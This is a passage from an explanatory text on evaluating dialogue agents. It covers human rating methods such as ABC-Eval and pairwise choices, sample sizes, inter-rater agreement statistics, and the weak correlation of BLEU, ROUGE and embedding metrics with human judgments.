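The methods so far leave the rater to decide what "engaging" or "consistent" means. Finch and colleagues tried to reduce that freedom with ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). Raters read a conversation and mark whether each of the agent's replies shows each of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting something the agent said earlier, ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or showing an understanding of the user's feelings. An agent's score for each behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it, which a developer can understand without knowing how generous the raters were.

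In a first pilot, raters applied the labels inconsistently. They handled four to nine labels at a time, and their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Finch and colleagues then divided the labels into smaller tasks of one to four labels. Among raters with graduate-level education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations were also different. The researchers later added training, in which raters label three prepared conversations, see their mistakes explained after each one, and may continue only if they make few mistakes on the third.

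For the main study, Finch and colleagues used the 400 conversations between students and four agents. They compared the 16 behaviour labels with 24 conventional ratings, which covered eight qualities by three methods: a 1–5 score for every reply, a 1–5 score for the whole conversation, and a choice between two conversations, with "neither" allowed. Raters from a professional labelling company did all the labelling and rating, and a second rater repeated it for 100 conversations. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the conventional ratings.

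To measure sensitivity, Finch and colleagues counted for how many of the six possible pairs of agents each label showed a significant difference.

| Quality | Yes/no behaviours | 1–5 per reply | 1–5 per conversation | Choice between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself: 5; repeats itself: 3; contradicts the user: 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Lacks empathy: 5; shows empathy: 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
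| Informativeness | False facts: 6; correct facts: 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user: 2; goes off topic: 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The behaviours do best except on relevance, where the ordinary scores are at least as good. Choices between conversations do poorly because Finch and colleagues had only 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of agents. They reduced the data for the other methods to 32 conversations per agent to match. With 32 choices, a researcher has a good chance of a significant result only if raters prefer one agent about three quarters of the time, whereas the same 32 conversations contain nearly 500 replies to label. The table is therefore a fair guide to what a small number of conversations can reveal, but it is of little use for judging choices made in the hundreds, as in the work of Smith and colleagues.

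Finch and colleagues then asked which labels, all applied by other people, predict how the students rated the quality of their own conversations. The best predictors concerned emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, and violations of common sense were among the strongest. Labels for knowledge, such as correct or false facts, predicted quality poorly. If this holds generally, Marta's opinion of the agent depends more on whether it notices that she misses her sister than on whether it knows when Alfama's tram line opened. However, the participants were students making casual conversation, and people who want information would probably care more about facts.

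The behaviours usually predicted quality better than the corresponding scores did, and choices between conversations predicted it worst. Together, the behaviours also explained more of the variation in quality, because most of the useful ones added separate information. Scores for whole conversations overlapped much more. Raters who liked a conversation seem to have given it higher scores on several qualities at once, so the eight scores provide less information than eight independent ones would.

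The final version of ABC-Eval, which keeps only the more useful labels, takes a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 25.6 minutes for all 16 labels. Scoring every reply takes 19.9 minutes, choosing between two conversations takes 4.4 minutes, and scoring a whole conversation takes 2.8 minutes. At $20 an hour, labelling 400 conversations would cost about $2,020 with the final version of ABC-Eval and about $370 with one set of scores per conversation. Finch and colleagues suggest that scores for whole conversations may be the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommend adding the behaviour labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

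The study covers only four agents, all chosen in 2021, and uses one group of raters. Finch and colleagues also tried students and Mechanical Turk workers, but too few students took part and too few workers passed the training, so other researchers may struggle to repeat the study with cheaper raters. They chose the final labels using the same data they used to compare those labels with the alternatives, so the labels' advantage is probably overstated. Any list of behaviours covers only the faults its designers thought of, so a new kind of fault would go uncounted until someone added a label for it.

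### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

The researchers who developed ACUTE-Eval soon adopted it in their own work. It was the main human evaluation in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot. The developers used agents' conversations with themselves for routine design decisions and conversations with people only for the final comparison.

Direct choices are still common. In November 2025 xAI gave a growing share of its users early builds of its Grok 4.1 model without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model for two weeks. The new model won 64.78% of the comparisons. Companies with millions of users can collect such choices far more cheaply than a laboratory can, and some also cite public voting sites. Researchers use choices too, often between replies to a prepared context. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, compared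 people's replies with models' replies and collected 42,000 judgments. Fifteen raters judged each comparison, using a five-point scale of preference instead of a plain choice.

Smaller studies often collect far fewer ratings. *Mem-PAL* (2025), a paper on assistants that remember their users, had two people compare pairs of conversations on 80 topics. They judged many of the pairs to be ties, which left fewer choices for establishing a winner.

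Researchers also still use scores and yes/no labels. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to how much the user knows, relies on 1–5 ratings of whole sessions. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people judge each reply. They rated how close it was in meaning to the reference reply from 1 to 5, and answered yes or no to whether it was reasonable. In a pilot, the researchers had asked raters to compare replies for reasonableness, but they dropped this method because raters could not consistently rank one reasonable reply above another. As agents improve, more pairs of replies will presumably both be reasonable, and raters will have to compare them on other qualities.

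### Choosing a method for two similar agents

Suppose a developer has two versions of a companion agent, both fluent and with replies of similar length, and wants to know which one people would rather talk to. Asking people to choose between individual replies probably won't tell her. Smith and colleagues' comparison between model sizes most resembles this case, and there such choices came out at 49%. Her remaining options are to have people score each conversation or choose between two conversations.

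The number of ratings she needs depends on the smallest difference she cares about. If raters prefer the better agent with probability *p*, the number of choices she needs is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equal agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True preference for the better agent | Choices needed |
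|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 56% | 540 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Smith and colleagues found a preference of 56% between the two model sizes when raters compared the models' conversations with people, so 540 choices is a reasonable target. With only 100 choices, she would get a significant result less than one time in five. She should also expect to lose some data. See and colleagues collected 500 choices for each comparison of interestingness and had about 300 left after removing careless workers. At that rate, she needs to collect about 900 to end up with 540.

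For 1–5 scores, the corresponding formula is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² conversations per agent, where d is the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. Smith and colleagues compared a large and a small agent, which scored 4.19 and 3.97 for preference. The standard deviations were around 1, so d is about 0.2, and detecting the difference reliably takes about 390 conversations with each agent. Finch and colleagues used 100 conversations per agent, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference about twice as large.

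An evaluator can sensibly use both scores and pairwise choices on the same conversations. She randomly assigns people to the two versions of the agent over the same days, so that changes in the pool of raters affect both equally, and asks each person for one score at the end. If each conversation takes about four minutes, as in those Smith and colleagues collected, 780 of them need about 50 hours of work. Other people then make 900 choices between pairs of these conversations, with each conversation appearing in two or three pairs. At about a minute per choice, this adds some 17 hours. If the scores and the choices favour the same version, the result is unlikely to come from how one group of raters uses a scale or from the length of the replies.

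She doesn't need behaviour labels until she has a specific suspicion, for example that the new version contradicts itself less. To detect a fall in self-contradictions from 5% to 3% of replies, she needs about 1,500 replies from each version, assuming that the errors are independent. The 390 conversations contain more than 2,300 replies, but each has only six, which gives an agent little chance to contradict what it said earlier.

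## How far do raters agree, and how much agreement is enough?

A rating is good evidence about an agent only if other people would have given a similar one. Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and label each one "specific" or "not specific". Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of replies that both labelled the same way. If they differ on ten replies, percentage agreement is 90%.

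### Agreement beyond chance

Raters agree on some replies by luck, and they do so more often when one label is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for this, applies to two raters:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. To find Ae, the evaluator multiplies the shares of replies that the two raters put in each category, then adds up the products.

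| | Each rater labels 50 replies specific | Each rater labels 10 replies specific |
|---|---|---|
| Both say specific | 45 | 5 |
| Both say not specific | 45 | 85 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When only ten of the 100 replies count as specific, the raters agree mostly on the ones that don't. Two people who each picked ten replies at random would agree on about 82 of the 100 without reading any. When one rater calls a reply specific, the other does so only half the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one of two labels is rare, kappa is close to this proportion. They think the low value is justified, because reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart.

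Other measures, such as Gwet's AC1, react less than kappa to a rare label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes AC1 as more stable when the labels are unbalanced. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 and 0.88 for the two cases. For a score such as SSA, though, raters need to be able to tell which replies are specific, so kappa, the stricter measure, seems more informative.

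The same thing happened with real ratings when Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated XiaoIce. Five crowdworkers labelled each of its 1,173 replies. They agreed more often on specificity than on sensibleness (81% against 77%), but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was lower for specificity (0.40 against 0.54) because more agreement was expected by chance. About 45% of the replies were sensible, so chance alone would produce roughly 50% agreement on sensibleness. Only 17% were specific by majority vote, and an alpha of 0.40 implies chance agreement of about 68%.

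### Scales, larger groups and missing ratings

Plain kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. Dialogue agent evaluations often use five raters or a scale from 1 to 5, and crowdworkers seldom rate every reply, so evaluators need other measures. In the table, p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of items that raters 1 and 2 put in category k, and p(k) is the share of all raters' ratings that fall in category k. Do is the average observed disagreement, and De is the average disagreement expected by chance.

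| Measure | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Ao = items with matching labels / all items | Two raters, any categories |
| Cohen's kappa | (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), with Ae = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k) | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − Do / De, with larger gaps weighted more | Two raters, ordered scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), with Ao averaged over pairs of raters and Ae = Σ p(k)² | Several raters, unordered categories, the same number of ratings for every item |
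| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De, with De taken from all ratings together | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing ratings allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | variance between items / total variance | Numerical scores |

Fleiss' kappa counts the pairs of raters who agree, because a group can agree in part. Five raters form ten pairs. If four of them call a reply specific and one doesn't, six pairs agree, or 60%. A three-to-two split gives 40%. When five crowdworkers labelled Meena's replies in static tests, their average agreement on specificity was 66%. If that is a percentage of pairs, average agreement was only slightly higher than a four-to-one split would give.

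Weighted kappa and alpha both depend on how the evaluator measures the distance between ratings. A two-point gap can count as twice as serious as a one-point gap, or four times as serious if the evaluator squares the gaps. With unordered labels and many ratings, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

James distinguishes versions of the intraclass correlation by whether they measure the reliability of a single rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores, and by whether they count differences in strictness as disagreement. Versions for absolute agreement include the variance between strict and lenient raters in the total variance, while versions for consistency leave it out.

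These choices can matter more than the data. Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, gaps in proportion | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, squared gaps | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
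| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

The two raters rank the items in the same order but never give the same score. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported "agreement of 0.71" unless the evaluator names the measure.

### What dialogue researchers report

In most studies, raters fall well short of perfect agreement about dialogue, and researchers describe similar values in very different words. Liu and colleagues had volunteers rate how appropriate replies were from 1 to 5. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), who introduced an automatic metric in *PONE*, had three volunteers rate replies from 1 to 6 on several qualities. The ranges in their rows cover four collections of conversations.

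| Ratings | Measure | Value | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, sensibleness | alpha | 0.42 | "reasonable" |
| Meena, specificity | alpha | 0.30 | "reasonable" |
| XiaoIce, sensibleness | alpha | 0.54 | "fairly strong" |
| XiaoIce, specificity | alpha | 0.40 | "fairly strong" |
| Liu and colleagues, appropriateness | kappa (median) | about 0.55 | "moderate to strong" |
| Lan and colleagues, fluency | kappa | 0.25–0.33 | "high" |
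| Lan and colleagues, coherence | kappa | 0.47–0.63 | "high" |
| Lan and colleagues, engagement | kappa | 0.33–0.63 | "high" |

Raters in Lan and colleagues' study agreed least about fluency, which is odd because it sounds like the most objective of the three qualities. The low agreement may be because most of the replies were fluent, which would give the fluency ratings the same problem as XiaoIce's specificity labels.

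The value of 0.55 slightly overstates how far the raters agreed, because Liu and colleagues dropped two of their 25 volunteers for having a kappa below 0.2 with the others. Removing people because they disagree with the rest raises agreement automatically, whether they were careless or just had different tastes.

### Why averages agree better than people do

Liu and colleagues also split the remaining 23 volunteers at random into two groups and averaged each group's scores for every reply. The two sets of averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on messages from Twitter and 0.96 on conversations about technical problems with Ubuntu, an operating system. The group averages agreed closely even though the individual volunteers had a kappa of only 0.55.

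Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose each score is the reply's real quality plus an error that differs from rater to rater. If r is the correlation between two single raters, a share r of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real quality and a share 1 − r from error. The average of k raters keeps all the variance from quality but only 1/k of the variance from error. The correlation between the averages of two such groups is therefore

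R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.55 and groups of 11 or 12, it gives 0.93, close to what Liu and colleagues found. The match can't be exact because kappa isn't a correlation. The replies also differed a lot in quality, from randomly chosen messages to answers written by people, which made them easy to rank.

Alpha fits the formula better because, for yes/no labels, it almost equals the share of variance that comes from differences between replies. The alpha values for Meena can therefore replace r.

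| Raters per reply | r = 0.30 (Meena, specificity) | r = 0.42 (Meena, sensibleness) | r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Adiwardana and colleagues had five raters judge each reply. With five raters, the share who call a reply specific has a reliability of only 0.68. Reaching 0.8 would take ten raters for specificity and six for sensibleness.

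A comparison between agents needs much less agreement on each reply, because the errors also cancel out across replies. Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the same version of Meena seven times with static tests and seven times with live conversations, generating new replies each time. The standard deviation of SSA was 2 percentage points for the static tests and 1 for the live ones. A difference of one or two points between agents would be hard to trust, but the 16-point gap between GenericBot (35%) and DialoGPT (51%) is large enough.

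Suppose an evaluator can pay for 1,000 specificity labels and r is 0.30. By the formula, the standard error of the agent's score is about 1.5 times as large if five raters label each of 200 replies as it is if one rater labels each of 1,000 replies. She should therefore have more replies labelled rather than use more raters per reply, as long as she spreads the work over many raters and has some replies labelled twice to check agreement.

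The calculation holds only if raters' errors are independent. If most raters share a bias, such as a preference for long replies, the formula counts it as part of the replies' quality.

### Repeating a whole evaluation

Live conversations seem less likely to produce consistent ratings, since every rater talks about something different. The organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for dialogue agents, discarded their live ratings because many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or against the instructions. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) developed a method to make such ratings reliable and tested it by running the same evaluation twice.

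Each crowdworker held six conversations, sending at least ten messages in each, and rated every conversation immediately afterwards. They used a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to respond to seven statements, for example that the conversation was fun or that the agent kept repeating itself. The researchers recorded each slider position as a number from 0 to 100.

Five of the six agents were real. The sixth was deliberately bad. It picked random replies from a collection of conversations, and part of each reply was replaced by words from somewhere else. The worker didn't know which agent was which. For each worker, Ji and colleagues tested whether the bad agent had scored significantly lower than the real ones, and if it hadn't, they discarded all of that worker's ratings.

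The more usual check asks workers to rate an item that is known to be good. Ji and colleagues point out that a worker who gives everything a high score will pass it. Their own check also doesn't require workers to agree with each other, so it avoids the circularity of dropping raters who disagree. But it is strict. In the first run 76 of 249 workers (31%) failed, and in the second 109 of 248 (44%) did. Most workers did a single set of six conversations, which gave the test only about 42 ratings for each of them, so it probably rejected some conscientious people.

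Finally, they standardised the scores by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. A harsh worker who gives scores between 10 and 40 then counts the same as a generous one who gives scores between 60 and 90. Each worker met only five of the ten agents, so a worker who happened to get the five best would have had a high average, which would have lowered those agents' standardised scores. Assigning the agents at random evens this out over many workers.

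Across the ten agents, the average scores from the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969. For individual statements, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96, except for the statement that the agent was obviously a chatbot, where it was 0.65. In a third run, Ji and colleagues gave workers a topic instead of letting them choose one, and the overall scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run.

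Individual workers agreed less. Ji and colleagues compared pairs of workers who were given the same set of agents. Among pairs who passed the check, the most common correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. Among pairs who failed, the correlations were spread almost evenly over the whole range, which is roughly what random answers would produce. Some of the disagreement between workers who passed must come from differences in their conversations, since a pair chose the same topic for the same agent only 5% of the time.

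The correlation of 0.969 is also less precise than it looks, because it is based on only ten agents. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.99. The agents were also easy to tell apart, with six scoring clearly above average and four clearly below. The correlation between the first and third runs drops from 0.98 for all ten agents to 0.92 for the six better ones and 0.80 for the four weaker ones.

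Ji and colleagues ran their study twice, each time testing all 45 pairs of agents for a significant difference at the 5% level. The two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of the pairs, so a developer who repeated the study would have reached a different conclusion for about eight pairs.

### Why a significant correlation proves little

Researchers often report a "statistically significant" correlation between two people's ratings, or between a metric's scores and human ratings. Ji and colleagues call this an extremely low bar. The test checks only whether the true correlation could be zero, and with enough data almost any correlation passes. With 100 replies, a Pearson correlation of 0.20 is significant at the 5% level, although one score accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other. With 1,000 replies, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough.

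Ji and colleagues cite a paper on USR, an automatic metric, that reported its raters' correlations as significant at the 1% level even though agreement on one quality was only 0.298. In Liu and colleagues' study, some metrics also passed the significance test with correlations of about 0.2, while the two groups of volunteers reached 0.95 on the same replies.

The same objection applies to kappa. Its inventor, Jacob Cohen, wrote in 1960 that knowing it "is beyond chance is trivial", since psychologists usually expect much more of a measurement. Artstein and Poesio, who quote him, recommend a confidence interval, which shows the range of values compatible with the data. In the example of two raters and 100 replies, the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80, and about 0.12 to 0.77 for the kappa of 0.44. Both values are significantly above zero, but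 the evaluator who got 0.44 can't tell whether her raters agree well or hardly at all. She needs more replies, especially specific ones.

### The dispute over thresholds

Two scales for judging agreement are in common use. Landis and Koch proposed one for medical data in 1977. Krippendorff, who devised alpha, proposed a stricter one in 1980 for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
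|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | slight | discard |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | fair | discard |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | moderate | discard |
| 0.6 to 0.67 | substantial | discard |
| 0.67 to 0.8 | substantial | tentative conclusions only |
| above 0.8 | almost perfect | good |

Every agreement value in the earlier table of dialogue ratings is below 0.67, so by Krippendorff's scale researchers should have discarded all of those ratings. He later became stricter and called 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

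Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only agreement values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, and they suggest 0.8 if a threshold is needed. But they doubt that one number suits every purpose, and note that researchers have built useful collections of labelled conversations with values of about 0.7. They would rather researchers report how many raters there were, whether they worked independently, and a table of who chose which label, so that readers can see whether raters disagreed about a rare category despite a good overall figure.

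Their advice is mainly for people who build labelled collections of text. There, several raters label a small sample to test the instructions, and then one person labels each remaining item, so the reliability of a single rater's labels matters. Evaluators of dialogue agents usually average many ratings, so for them the reliability of the average is a better test than a cut-off meant for single raters. According to James, Wong and Paritosh proposed such a measure, k-rater reliability, in 2022 because agreement between single raters often understates how stable the combined ratings are.

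Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, question whether raters ought to agree. They examined 135 papers with human evaluations from text generation conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported any agreement statistic, and 9 of those used one that didn't suit their data. The averages were 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 for alpha. They argue that such low values are normal when people judge qualities like fluency or usefulness, because two people can hold different and equally valid opinions. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), they warned that researchers who focus on removing disagreement may reward text that is less like human language.

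An evaluator could raise agreement on specificity by telling raters that any reply of fewer than five words is not specific. The raters would then agree almost perfectly, but they would have to mark "Alfama, obviously!" as a generic answer to a question about where to go in Lisbon, even though it names a particular neighbourhood.

Amidei and colleagues propose that researchers report a correlation as well as an agreement coefficient. In their main example, three experts had rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures whether raters put items in the same order, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second.

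The gamma of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because gamma leaves out every pair of items to which either rater gave equal scores. It measures only how consistently the raters put the remaining pairs in the same order. On a four-point scale with thousands of items, leaving out ties excludes a large share of the pairs. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations.

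The example also supports only part of their argument. Its experts differ in strictness but agree about which descriptions are better, and Ji and colleagues' standardisation deals with differences in strictness. If people had different and equally valid opinions about which reply is better, the correlation and kappa would both fall, so reporting both would not help.

Study design also causes some disagreement. *RankME* (2018) criticises earlier research for attributing inconsistent ratings to individual preferences. Its method, in which raters compare several texts and give each a number on an open scale, produced significantly more consistent ratings than the traditional methods. Finch and colleagues also found that agreement rose after they gave raters fewer behaviour labels at a time. An evaluator who finds low agreement should therefore check her instructions and raters before concluding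 that the quality is a matter of taste.

### Keeping the disagreement

If some disagreement is legitimate, averaging the ratings loses information. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* traces disagreement to the rater, the material and the context. If an agent answers Marta's message about her sister with "At least you have more space now," one rater may find this funny and another unkind, and more careful instructions won't make them agree. But if they disagree because one of them missed that the sister had moved out, better instructions or a second reading would help.

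The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to record how many raters chose each label, which is called a soft label. Suppose all five raters call each of agent A's replies sensible, but only three of the five say the same of each of agent B's. Under majority vote, both agents score 100%. With soft labels, B scores 60%, so a developer can see that raters disagreed about its replies.

Other researchers model the raters as well as the ratings. Amidei (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, suggests using item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability simultaneously. Applied to ratings, it estimates each text's quality and each judge's bias, so a 3 from a harsh judge can count for more than a 3 from a generous one. James describes more recent models that learn a representation of each rater to separate the rater's habits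 from the difficulty of the item, and recommends checking whether particular groups of raters disagree systematically.

An evaluator needs a fair number of ratings from one person to learn that person's rating habits. In Ji and colleagues' study, most workers rated six conversations, enough for a rough estimate of how strict each one was. In many live evaluations, each person holds one conversation and gives one score. A low score could then come from a harsh rater, a bad conversation or a difference in taste, and no model can separate these causes.

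## Can a reference reply or perplexity replace human ratings?

Researchers have long relied on two kinds of score based on recorded conversations to save the cost of human ratings. Reference-based metrics compare the agent's reply with the reference reply. Perplexity measures how well the agent predicts the reference reply, word by word. Both are useful only as far as they agree with human ratings.

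### Counting shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation, where two good translations of a sentence tend to use similar words. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: single words for n = 1, pairs of neighbouring words for n = 2, and so on. For each length it computes a precision:

Pₙ = n-grams in the agent's reply that also occur in the reference reply / all n-grams in the agent's reply

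An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference reply, so an agent gains nothing by repeating one common word. BLEU-N then combines the precisions up to length N:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b is a penalty for short replies. Without it, a single matching word would get a perfect score. If the agent's reply has c words and the reference has r, b is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. (The formula that Liu and colleagues print divides by the n-grams of the reference instead, which would measure recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers.)

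In their cinema example, the recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Suppose an agent answers, "Nah, I hate movies, let's do something active." Ignoring punctuation, seven of this reply's eight words occur in the reference, so P₁ is 7/8. Five of its seven word pairs occur there too, so P₂ is 5/7. The reference has nine words, so b = e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88. BLEU-2 is therefore 0.88 × √(7/8 × 5/7) = 0.70. The sensible reply about the Turing film shares no words with the reference, so its P₁ and BLEU-2 are both 0.

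ROUGE-L, developed to evaluate summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the reply about movies, this sequence has seven words, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/9, and their harmonic mean, the usual way to combine them, is 0.82. METEOR also combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall in its original version. It matches words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, so "film" can match "movie", and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered in many short pieces.

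| Reply to the suggestion of a film | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nah, I hate movies, let's do something active." | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reply, also invented, makes no sense but gets the best score on all three metrics. It differs from the reference by one word, and none of the metrics captures that this word reverses the meaning.

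### Comparing meanings instead of words

Word embeddings avoid the need for exact matching. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

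Liu and colleagues tested three scores of this kind:

- Embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each reply and compares the two means.
- Vector extrema keeps, for each position in the vectors, the value furthest from zero. If three words have the values 0.1, −0.8 and 0.3 in one position, the average is −0.13 and the extreme is −0.8. Common words tend to have small values because they occur everywhere, so this method gives more weight to rarer, more informative words.
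- Greedy matching builds no vector for the whole reply. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply, averages the similarities, and repeats this in the other direction.

The Turing reply can earn some credit on these scores, but only for resembling a refusal. Like the word-overlap metrics, they are computed without the context, so they don't reflect that the reply is a good answer to a film suggestion.

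### How well the scores matched people's ratings

Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from conversations about technical problems with Ubuntu. Each context had five replies: one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, two chosen by programs that search for a suitable existing message, one written by a neural network, and one written by a person. This made 100 replies per dataset. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and ratings from 23 volunteers.

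| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric correlated significantly with human ratings on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suspect that good answers there depend on particular technical terms, which the agents seldom produced. On Twitter the best metric was BLEU-2, with a correlation of 0.36. This fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, so part of the agreement came from matches that hardly affect the meaning. BLEU-4 was nearly useless for single replies because it needs four matching words in a row, and all but four examples scored practically zero.

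Length also affected the metrics more than it affected human ratings. When a reply and its reference differed by more than about six words, the average BLEU-1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.10, while the volunteers' average rating fell only from 2.66 to 2.57.

Automatic metrics can give good replies low scores and bad replies high ones. In one conversation, someone learns how many people a stadium holds, and the reference reply thanks the other person at some length. Volunteers liked the shorter reply "Makes sense. thanks!", but the metrics gave it a low score. In another, someone says they have never felt so sad, and the reply says the speaker is "just so happy for you". This reply got high embedding scores, probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the reference reply.

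The study is small and ten years old. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, and the real uncertainty is larger because the replies come from only 20 contexts. BLEU-2 also had the highest correlation of nine metrics, which is partly due to luck. People wrote four of the five replies to each context, so machines wrote few of them, and none came from a modern language model. The study is better evidence that the scores can fail badly than of how badly they fail in general.

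A larger study suggests that 0.36 was a lucky result. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, used 500 replies to 100 contexts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. With a single reference reply, BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.03 with human ratings.

A metric can clearly separate two agents and still be weak evidence that one is better. On Ubuntu, the embedding average gave 0.58 to one neural network and 0.13 to a simpler one, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The first agent may be much better, but the narrow margins show only that the measurement is repeatable, and on the same kind of data this metric had no significant correlation with people's judgments.

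Word overlap is also easy to exploit. ConvAI2, the 2018 competition, scored agents on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words. Its organisers, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that an agent that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 out of 100, while the best real entry scored 19.5. The answer is a string of frequent words, some of which occur in almost any reply.

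### More reference replies

One remedy is to collect more than one acceptable reply. Gupta and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write four more replies to each of the 6,740 contexts in the DailyDialog test set. In a check on 100 contexts, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. A metric compares the agent's reply with all five references and keeps the highest score.

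In one example, a customer in a restaurant asks for the check, and the recorded answer is a question about how everything was. An agent replied that it would grab the check and be right back. People gave this reply the top rating of 5, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03. The score rose to 0.33 with all the references, including new ones such as "i'll get it right away".

| Metric | Spearman correlation, one reference | Spearman correlation, five references |
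|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every metric improved with the extra references, which also corrected a ranking. With one reference, BLEU-2 scored replies written by people (0.051) below those of three of the four agents, the best of which got 0.066. With several references, people scored clearly higher, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best agent. The second comparison may somewhat favor people, because each worker wrote four replies to the same context and the human reply under test was one of them, so it could share habits of wording with the references.

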